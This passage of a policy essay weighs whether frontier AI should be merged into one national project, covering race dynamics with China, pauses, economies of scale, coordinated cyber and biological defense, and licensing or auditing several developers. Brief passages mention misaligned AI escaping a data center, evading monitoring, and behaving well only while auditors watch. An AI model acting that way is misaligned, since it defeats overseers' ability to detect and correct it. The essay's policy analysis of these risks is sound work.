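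The 15 percent figure is a rough estimate from surveys of experts, and the model assumes that pausing makes a system completely safe. The model also lets each country choose only once, so neither can stop racing when it sees the other stop. I trust the model as evidence that self-interest doesn't always favor racing, but not as a prediction of whether China would pause.

People disagree about whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think the story of a race comes mostly from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do. But in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop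 superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is evidence about one company, not the Chinese government, and a secret state program wouldn't show up in public statements.

If China isn't racing, an American project could prompt it to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so it should race whatever its rival does. They argue that this understates the dangers of a race, so they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. They also doubt that winning would let a country dominate the others, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, because it gets 1 instead of 0. It is therefore important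 not to convince the rival that a race has begun.

The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the ranking could change. If losing control of AI would be worse than being dominated by a rival, mutual racing might be worth less than 0, and holding back would then be best whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country can influence its rival through agreements, inspections and penalties for breaking the rules.

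A country could also threaten to sabotage any rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such threats a possible way to buy time, but a temporary and dangerous one. As AI projects become better protected against hackers, the only credible threat left may be a missile strike on a data center. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may also stop needing large data centers that an enemy can find.

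These works are less independent than they look, since Leonard Dung is an author of all three. Their case against provoking China is still fairly persuasive, because it assumes only that Chinese leaders' decisions depend partly on what they expect America to do, not that China is peaceful or trustworthy. A national project announced as a race would make them expect the worst. An international project that included China would avoid this but would be much harder to set up.

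### A project founded to win

The third premise is that a single project could stop, but that doesn't mean it would. The program that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, for example, would exist to reach AGI first. Such a project would probably recruit people who believed in that goal and judge its managers by their progress toward it. Managers who proposed a six-month pause would have to explain to Congress why they were giving up the lead that taxpayers had funded.

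The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program, but hardly any of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. The project continued after the original reason for it was gone, though the parallel with an AI project isn't exact, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

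Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the government wanting to use a lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI globally but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Events in September 2026 support their objection, since several company leaders called for a slower pace and the president opposed it. If all frontier development had belonged to one national project, the person with the most authority over it would have opposed slowing down.

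A different government might be more cautious. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and do Rosario expected renewed efforts in Congress to write AI safety rules. The founders of a project could also commit it in advance to stopping at certain danger signs, and let outsiders check that it did. But a single project leaves the whole decision to whoever is in charge at the critical moment, so either all frontier development in the country stops or none of it does. With several developers, OpenAI could stop for 11 days and Anthropic for six weeks while their government opposed slowing down.

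A pause is meant to keep AI under its developers' control, so the argument that a single project could pause depends partly on misaligned AI having the advantage over defenders, but not on human attackers having it. If defenders can contain escaped systems, a pause prevents much less harm. Good defense against other countries also makes a merger less necessary for pausing, because coming second is less dangerous for a country that can protect itself. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if a safe loss is worth 0.3, two evenly matched countries can sustain a joint pause when the harm from losing control is as low as 0.8. That is about half the minimum harm required when a safe loss is worth nothing.

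## Do economies of scale in compute and talent justify one project?

One project might be worth having even if it never paused, because separate developers may be paying several times over for the same work. The argument resembles the usual case for one water company in a town, where a second set of pipes under every street would cost a lot and bring few benefits.

### What would make frontier AI a natural monopoly?

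A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, then however one divides Q into two parts, Q1 and Q2,

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Frontier AI fits this description best if developing a model is expensive however few people use it, copying the finished model to serve one more customer costs very little, and research output grows at least in proportion to the resources behind it. Under that last condition, a project with three times the chips and staff makes at least three times as much progress. If output grows more slowly, several teams may together discover more than one big team would, which offsets some of the savings from having a single project.

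Vipra and Korinek (2023) made an early version of the case in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. GPT-4 had cost OpenAI over $100 million to train, but answering a question with it was cheap. The same model could plan a holiday or check computer code, so one company could serve many markets without building a new model for each. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, while competition among weaker models would be intense. They added in a footnote that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, because no other company would duplicate its training runs, but that it would also gain a lot of market power.

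We now have a better idea of what a merger might save, because Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $0.6 billion to free use, which leaves at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use. If three companies with identical bills merged, did the research once and kept all their customers, their combined bill would fall from about $27 billion to $15 billion.

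This is the most a merger could save, since it assumes that the three companies do the same research and that their customers would be equally happy with one product. Goldstein and Salib think fixed costs are a smaller problem. In their example, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving customers, and earns over $10 billion. Anthropic's accounts suggest that Goldstein and Salib underestimate fixed costs, because their $1 billion covers training one model and leaves out most research.

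But Goldstein and Salib are right that fixed costs have to be judged against the size of the market. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in those six months. It had an operating loss of $693 million for the period but an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If a company can roughly break even while several rivals sell similar products, the market has room for more than one. A single firm might still be cheaper for society, but costs alone aren't yet forcing the others out.

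### Costs and competitors in 2026

Using data from the research organization Epoch AI, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. These estimates count only the share of the hardware's cost used up during the run, so they are lower than some other figures. Total spending on computing has grown much faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front.

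OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) had the most computing power of any AI developers in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

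Other measures show more competitors. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price, a number that rose from two to eight in three years. This count overstates how many developers can build the most capable systems, because a developer can qualify with a cheap model of middling quality. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic". But quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, and developers usually stay among the eight for only a few months.

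Vipra and Korinek were therefore right about competition behind the frontier, but there has been more competition at the frontier than they expected. Their emphasis has changed too, with Korinek and Vipra (2025) describing "fierce competition" among the leading companies and treating natural monopoly as a future possibility. *Neural Network Effects*, a 2024 Institute for New Economic Thinking article about their analysis, reported that some observers thought the leading companies were barely covering the cost of serving customers.

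After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic kept about 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. The increase might mean that competition has weakened, but it could also come from a shortage, which raises prices even when there are many sellers. Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it can supply. High margins also make it easier for several companies to pay for their own research.

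Costs could still drive most companies out. Anthropic's spending on computing quadruples every year, and few companies could sustain that unless their revenue kept growing almost as fast. The largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on growth.

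Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that was far better than GPT-4 and had cost just over $5 million to train, though Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this excludes research costs. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so after two years it would be an eighth of what it was. They argue that railroads would have been a much less troublesome monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. Railroads eventually lost much of their advantage to trucks anyway. If a government created a single AI project because of high costs, the legal monopoly could easily remain after those costs had fallen.

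Economists disagree about whether a company with more users will keep pulling ahead because it collects more data. Goldstein and Salib think user data matters less than it used to, because developers now improve models largely by having them practice on problems in virtual environments, which engineers can build without users. In the model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), by contrast, newer training methods strengthen the feedback between use and quality, and past a certain threshold the industry tips toward monopoly. So far, the growing number of competitors supports Goldstein and Salib's view. But if AI agents learn a lot from doing customers' work, the company with the most customers could gain an advantage that engineers at other companies can't reproduce.

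### How much faster would a merged project be?

Suppose research speed grows with computing power raised to some power e. Merging k equal developers then multiplies the speed by

k^e

With three developers and e = 1, the merged project is three times as fast as each was alone. If e is 0.5, it is about 1.7 times as fast. The true value is uncertain, but it is probably below 1 because researchers run their most promising experiments first, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

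Because developers aren't equal, merging them gives a smaller speedup over the current leader. If the leader has a share s of the pooled computing power, the merged project does research (1/s)^e times as fast as the leader did. At e = 0.5, merging five equal developers makes research 2.2 times as fast, but if one of the five has 40 percent of the total, the merged project is only about 1.6 times as fast as that developer was.

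These figures leave out the costs of merging. A bigger organization is usually more bureaucratic, and separate developers also learn from one another, through publications, rumors and studying each other's products. Suppose bureaucracy costs the merged project a quarter of its speed. Suppose also that each of three separate developers learns 20 percent as much from each rival as it discovers for itself, so it advances 1.4 times as fast as it would in isolation. The table shows what remains of the gain:

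| Value of e | Speed compared with one isolated developer | After bureaucracy | Compared with developers that learn from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Both deductions are invented, but they show that a merger could plausibly slow research. At e = 0.5, the merged project is slightly slower than the developers it replaced, although it has three times the computing power of each. A well-run project could avoid some of this loss by keeping three independent teams that share everything they find. Its managers would have to resist choosing one approach early, and would give up some of the savings that justified the merger.

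Bad management could easily slow a project by more than a quarter. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failed training run. Rival companies make these decisions differently, and customers, investors and staff can move to whichever company makes them best. A merged project has one set of managers, and outsiders have nobody to compare them with. It would probably be run worse than the best of several rivals, even if it was run better than the average one.

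Google's history is a warning against putting all the resources in one place. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the company had more money and computing power than any startup. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. If a government had merged all American AI research in 2017, Google would have been the obvious company to run it.

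Talent is harder to pool than chips. Vipra and Korinek note that it takes years to train people who can build frontier models, so a merger would bring existing experts together without adding any. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that research staff account for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model. A merger might also lose some of these experts. The US government's June order restricting Fable 5 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and a national project with security clearances might have to exclude them.

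### Would the savings make AI safer?

People who favor pooling often argue that it avoids duplicated work, speeds up capability research, and gives safety research more computing power and staff. Only the last claim is directly an argument about safety.

It is hard to tell how much work developers duplicate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final runs also took a small share of this spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax.

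If three companies like OpenAI merged and avoided only the repeated final runs, they would save $1 billion out of $15 billion, or about 7 percent. If half of their other research was also identical, they would save about 37 percent. Companies rarely publish their failed experiments, so they probably do repeat one another's mistakes. But some apparent duplication is useful, because a second team may notice an error in the first team's result or make a failed idea work.

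A merged project could use these savings for safety. Gan's model of the AI race assumes that developers devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research, and even the smaller saving could roughly double that share. But the project could just as well use the savings for capabilities or return them to taxpayers.

Faster capability research may make AI more dangerous. A project that was 1.7 times as fast would make a year's progress in about seven months. If safety research sped up by the same factor, researchers would still know as much about safety when each new capability arrived. But legislatures wouldn't write laws or hospitals fix their software any faster, so defenders would find it harder to keep pace. The extra speed helps safety only if the project uses the five months it gained to slow down at a more dangerous stage, or if it reaches that stage before a less careful rival.

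The claim about safety research is more promising. One large team with the best model and plenty of computing power could run experiments that were too expensive for any of its predecessors. Its researchers would also have no commercial reason to keep useful findings from one another, as rival companies sometimes do, especially when a safety technique also improves a product. Vipra and Korinek likewise think a concentrated industry may take more account of safety risks, though mainly because it would be in less of a hurry.

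### Sharing without a merger

Developers can already share safety findings, and this could achieve more than a merger. Suppose three safety teams each produce ten useful findings a year. If output grows with the square root of team size (e = 0.5), a merged team would produce about 17. If the separate teams publish everything, each developer will have more than 17 findings to use, provided that more than about 37 percent of what each of the other two teams finds is new. If output grows in proportion to team size (e = 1), a merged team does at least as well as the separate ones, however much they share. Sharing also works badly for findings that apply to only one company's model and for those a company would rather keep secret.

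Rivals can share computing power too. xAI built its data centers to compete with companies like Anthropic, but Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Clawdbytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic computing power while competing with it, and Amazon and Google have invested in it. Neither these deals nor a merger would create more chips. A government that wanted independent safety researchers to have a large cluster could rent one for them. It could also rent computing power that frontier developers aren't using, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power goes to other uses.

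The argument from economies of scale does not depend on attack outpacing defense, because separate companies can repeat the same experiments either way. Even if defense keeps pace, a merger can save money, and safety researchers may do better work with more computing power. But saving money is a reason to merge in any industry with high fixed costs, and the savings have to be weighed against worse management and fewer approaches. On its own, the argument supports efficiency more than security. Where it supports safety, developers could get many of the same benefits by publishing their findings and renting chips.

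## Does defense keep pace only if someone coordinates it?

So far, defense keeping pace with attack has been an assumption. Keeping pace requires people to fix software, develop vaccines and watch for outbreaks, and whoever pays for that work often gets only a small part of the benefit. If defense keeps pace only when someone coordinates this work, there is a case for central coordination even in a world where defense keeps pace. It is less clear that this coordination has to include control over who builds AI.

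### Why people buy too little defense

Some defenses, such as a hospital's backups of its records, mainly protect the people who pay for them. Others also protect people who paid nothing. A vaccinated person is often less likely to infect the neighbors, a city that tests its sewage for new diseases may warn the world, and a programmer who fixes shared software protects everyone who installs the new version. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily exclude those who didn't pay.

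Suppose ten hospital groups use the same free program, and a thorough security review of it would cost $10 million. Each group would gain $2 million from the review. A group that paid for it alone would lose $8 million, so none would do it. If the ten groups split the cost equally, each would pay $1 million for a $2 million benefit.

A voluntary split is hard to arrange because groups that refuse to pay still benefit. If nine groups pay about $1.1 million each, the tenth gains $2 million without paying. Six groups could share the cost and still profit, so the deal would remain worthwhile for the rest if up to four refused, and every group would like to be one of the four. A government could solve this by taxing all ten. The groups could also sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, so any group that refused would lose the review.

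Sometimes one beneficiary gains enough from a shared defense to pay for all of it. If one of the ten groups gained $12 million from the review, it would buy the review by itself. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat may be in a similar position, because their business depends heavily on open-source software (code that anyone can use and modify). TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* describes the two companies' Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws in such software and deliver tested fixes. More than 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies run on open-source software, but some critical programs have no maintainers or only a handful of unpaid ones.

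Early results from 2026 suggest that people fix their own software faster than shared software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), companies used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Meanwhile, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, since many of the reports to maintainers were only weeks old.

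### Who has to make the effort?

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Sometimes total effort matters. When AI finds thousands of flaws in shared software, each one that somebody checks and fixes makes the software a little safer, whoever does the work. In other cases only the best contribution matters. If several laboratories use AI to design a vaccine against a new pathogen, the world mostly needs the best design. And sometimes everyone's safety is limited by the weakest contributor. If nine suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and a tenth doesn't, a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen will order from the tenth.

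The best use of extra money depends on which of these applies. Suppose nine organizations each put 8 units of effort into defense, a tenth puts in 2, and a donor can pay for 3 more. If total effort matters, the donor can give the money to any of them, and the total will rise from 74 to 77. If only the best effort matters, the money should go to one of the nine, raising the best from 8 to 11. If the weakest effort matters, only giving it to the tenth helps, because that raises the minimum from 2 to 5.

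The weakest contributor may lack the means to do better. Corsi and colleagues note that people with poor internet connections or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI for defense, while attackers can still use it against them. They also think defense usually takes more collaboration than attack. A legal duty helps if the weakest contributor could do better but won't, but a contributor that can't do better needs money or technical help.

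### Defensive acceleration and its critics

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. Suppose AI that can help design a pandemic pathogen would arrive in 2028 and broad vaccines in 2030. Bringing the vaccines forward by two years would close the gap, as would delaying the AI by two years or moving each by one year. Either a world government or a few charitable foundations could follow this principle, since it isn't tied to any particular actor.

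Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, calls for faster progress on defenses, and its "d" also stands for decentralization. Buterin favors defenses that people can use without giving an authority control over them, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines and secure software. A central authority strong enough to protect everyone might also be strong enough to oppress them.

Decentralized defense works best when people can buy it for themselves, as a school can buy an air filter. Public goods still need money from somewhere, and Buterin helped design a way to raise it. Under quadratic funding, which he proposed with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, a central fund tops up small donations, and a project receives

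(√c1 + √c2 + … + √cn)²

where c1 to cn are the individual donations. If each of the ten hospital groups gave $100,000, the review would receive the full $10 million. If one group dropped out, the total would fall to $8.1 million and the review wouldn't go ahead, so every group has a strong reason to give. But the donations come to only $1 million, so the fund has to supply the other $9 million. Quadratic funding lets people choose projects without a central committee, but a government or a rich donor still has to put up most of the money. The organizers also have to stop one donor from posing as ten.

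The essay series The Course Correct makes a more basic criticism of what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety depends mainly on developing defensive technology faster. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls along its borders, which shift the defense-to-offense balance with one rival from 1:2 to 3:1. But another neighbor has a secret stockpile of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. If the balance with this neighbor is now 1:50, the geometric mean across both conflicts is about 1:4, which favors offense.

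The Course Correct admits that nobody knows the right way to combine such ratios. The example also assumes that walls stop people, and the danger might disappear if many still crossed the border. But better defense can also move danger in more ordinary ways. A country that stockpiles protective equipment may frighten a neighbor into arming. Criminals who find banks too hard to attack may turn to clinics. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the consultant Florian Pouchet says the businesses most exposed to cyberattacks are often in less regulated sectors.

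This criticism applies most strongly to rival states, and much less to a vaccine that protects everyone from a lone terrorist. The Course Correct also describes some defensive acceleration as very promising, especially in biotechnology. It calls for more attention to alliances and to institutions that investigate threats. In one respect that means more coordination, because somebody has to notice when one group's defense endangers another.

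### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Since April 2026, Anthropic has given defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, the largest published test of giving defenders a head start. Within about a month, the first 50 or so organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

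Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software itself. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had published these totals:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| AI found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without this review, often at the maintainers' request. Anthropic says human review is the main bottleneck.

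*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical and counts only 217 fixes. It reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they didn't describe real security flaws. *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis by KIberblick, explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. It also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

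VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic implied. That may be right, but attackers would also exploit few of them if Anthropic kept the details secret until people had installed the fixes, as it tries to do. So we can't tell from the low number whether the program is unnecessary or working well.

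A fix protects nobody until people install it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports a study by the security company Tuskira of roughly the first nine weeks of Anthropic's program for finding software flaws. The program found about 25 confirmed flaws a day, while maintainers visibly fixed about 1.5. At that rate, they would need almost three years to clear the backlog from those nine weeks. Tuskira estimates that companies install a fix three to five months after the flaw is privately reported. The delay is partly sensible, because a hasty fix can break other software.

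Attackers may not take that long. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80 percent reliability, based on how long human experts would need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Both did so well that AISI's longest tasks were too short to measure them properly.

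AISI also tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts against a small, weakly defended network. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much better protected one in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took about 43 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 15 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

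AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff or AI system was responding to the attacks. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, warns that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team. The NCSC still advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours, not days.

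The low price could help defenders too, since a network's owner could pay $168 to find the weak points before an attacker does. But the owner also needs access to the model and staff who can fix what it finds, which a large bank probably has and a village clinic may lack.

CSET, a Georgetown University research center that studies technology and security, concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attack or defense in cyberspace. AI could do protective work that currently overwhelms people. If it does that work reliably and defenders keep up with newly discovered flaws, AI could help them more than it helps attackers, because defenders can slow and obstruct intruders. CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed". Defenders who rely on AI may add new weaknesses or put too much information in one place, such as a list of thousands of unfixed flaws that would be worth stealing.

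Actual attacks also seem to be increasing. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognizing when attackers used AI. On this evidence, defenders are better than ever at finding flaws but are falling behind at fixing them. Cyber defense could still keep pace, but it isn't clearly doing so now.

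### Biological defense is slower

The evidence in biology is thinner and less encouraging. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write workable lab instructions for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, and the finding covers only the threat, not defenses against it. Nobody publishes totals for biological defense comparable to Anthropic's counts of flaws found and fixed.

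AI may speed up vaccine design, but even a perfect design would take much longer to protect people than a software fix. Companies can copy a fix at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine still has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. The first widely authorized Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days for a future pandemic.

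AI companies have started work on defense too. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program aims to speed up the development of biological defenses. Amodei has written that attack and defense in biology are currently unequal, but that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. These goals and hopes don't yet show that defenders can keep up.

Public funding can also disappear quickly. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. Laboratories can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other kind. If one government paid for all such research, a single decision could end it. Having several funders makes this less likely, though each may be tempted to leave the expense to the others.

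### What kind of coordination does defense need?

Defense needs funding for work that benefits everyone, early access to capable AI for defenders, and some way to make sure people install fixes. All three are central functions in the sense that companies and hospitals won't provide enough of them on their own.

Money would help most where volunteers are overloaded. Governments could pay open-source maintainers or hire reviewers, and maintain vaccine factories between pandemics. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption among seven areas for American policy. They also want to avoid creating regulators that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies, so they evidently think stronger defenses are compatible with having several AI developers.

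Several developers already give defenders early access. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In August it began letting more defenders see what its stronger Mythos 5 model finds without letting them use the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that vetted defenders can use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. But Glasswing included only about 200 organizations in June, and Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best available tools.

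Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If defenders have a six-month head start and each fix takes five months to reach users, only flaws found in the first month will be fixed in time. If fixes take three months, flaws found in the first three months will be fixed in time. Getting fixes to users two months faster therefore gives defenders as much extra time to find flaws as delaying the other models' release by two months.

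As with a pause, a single project could offer defenders a longer head start, but so could a rule binding every domestic developer. Neither would stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model. Having several developers also gives defenders alternatives when one company's safeguards block legitimate work, as when Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2.

Duties to install fixes matter most where one weak organization endangers others. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for essential services, cover data centers and IT providers, and require organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Putting such duties on unpaid maintainers would be unfair and probably useless, since they might quit. The companies that profit from the software are better able to test and install fixes, and governments can help those that can't afford to. Central monitoring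 also helps. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organizations to suspected break-ins.

None of this work becomes much easier if one organization builds all frontier AI. That organization might find flaws faster, but people already find flaws much faster than they can fix them. AI can write and test more of the fixes, but several companies' models can do that, so it doesn't require a single developer. A single developer would also still have to persuade hospitals to shut down their scanners for updates.

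The campaign against smallpox shows that central coordination can work with more than one producer. The disease could return from any country where it survived, so the outcome depended on the weakest contributor. The World Health Organization coordinated vaccination and the search for remaining cases, while the Soviet Union and the United States, rivals in the Cold War, both supplied vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Human attackers or a misaligned AI would adapt to the defense, which smallpox didn't do, so defense against AI-aided attacks would need to continue indefinitely.

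Most of these measures protect against human attackers. Well-maintained software and quick warnings would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to spread, but containing one could require shared plans for detecting it and shutting it down.

The argument for coordinating defense holds even if attackers don't have the advantage. Coordination is most useful when defenders could keep up but no single organization has enough reason to pay for the necessary work. It requires public funding, early access and enforceable duties for the organizations that run important systems, all of which are compatible with several AI developers.

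## Could regulating several developers achieve the same?

A single project is supposed to stop developers from cutting corners, leave fewer chances for a misaligned AI, put release decisions in one place and make a pause possible. None of these goals obviously requires a single owner. In Gan's model, which assumes that everyone obeys, a common rule slows the race exactly as much as a merger would. In practice, a rule needs inspectors to enforce it, and developers could gain a lot by getting around it.

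### A rule for each benefit

Minimum safety standards would address the race to the bottom. Suppose each of five developers could release its next model six weeks earlier by skipping tests for deception. If the law requires all five to run the tests, none of them falls behind the others by doing so.

A fixed list of tests is easy to enforce, but a developer could game it by training its model on similar tests, testing an early version and releasing a later one, or describing a new model as a minor update. Regulators could instead ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. A developer that wanted a model to do its AI research might argue that the model can't copy itself out of the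 data center, and that monitoring would catch it in time if it tried. The developer would have to support both claims, and the regulator would need to see the underlying records, since a developer could leave out an unfavorable experiment. The regulator would also need staff who can find flaws in a well-written argument.

The risk from misaligned AI also depends on the number of developers, which licenses can limit. If each developer independently has the 5 percent risk assumed earlier, going from ten licensed developers to three lowers the total risk from 40 to 14 percent. With five developers, audits would have to lower each one's risk to about 1 percent for the total to match the 5 percent risk of a single unaudited project. A government could also audit its own project, so licensing probably can't remove the single project's advantage, though it can make it much smaller in absolute terms.

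Auditors would have to know which models exist, what developers use them for internally, and how they behave when they don't seem to be under test. A developer could hide a model, and a misaligned model could behave well until the auditors left. Many regulators decide which systems to audit by the amount of computation used in training. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that South Korean and Chinese frameworks both set the threshold for advanced systems at around 10^26 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). A developer could stop just below it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes another way around such thresholds, in which a developer lets a model spend more computation on each task and then trains on the better answers. A threshold that counts only the original training run would miss the extra computation.

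A joint release decision could guard against the unilateralist's curse better than a single project could. In the earlier example, a majority of five approved a harmful release 3 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a single decider. But the voters shouldn't be the developers, because each one gains when a rival's product is late. If the other four always voted no, even an excellent model would never be released. A panel of independent evaluators would avoid this problem, provided they could try the model before voting. Inspectors would also have to know who holds copies of the weights. A developer could evade the panel by calling a wide release a trial, adding dangerous features after approval, or publishing through a foreign subsidiary.

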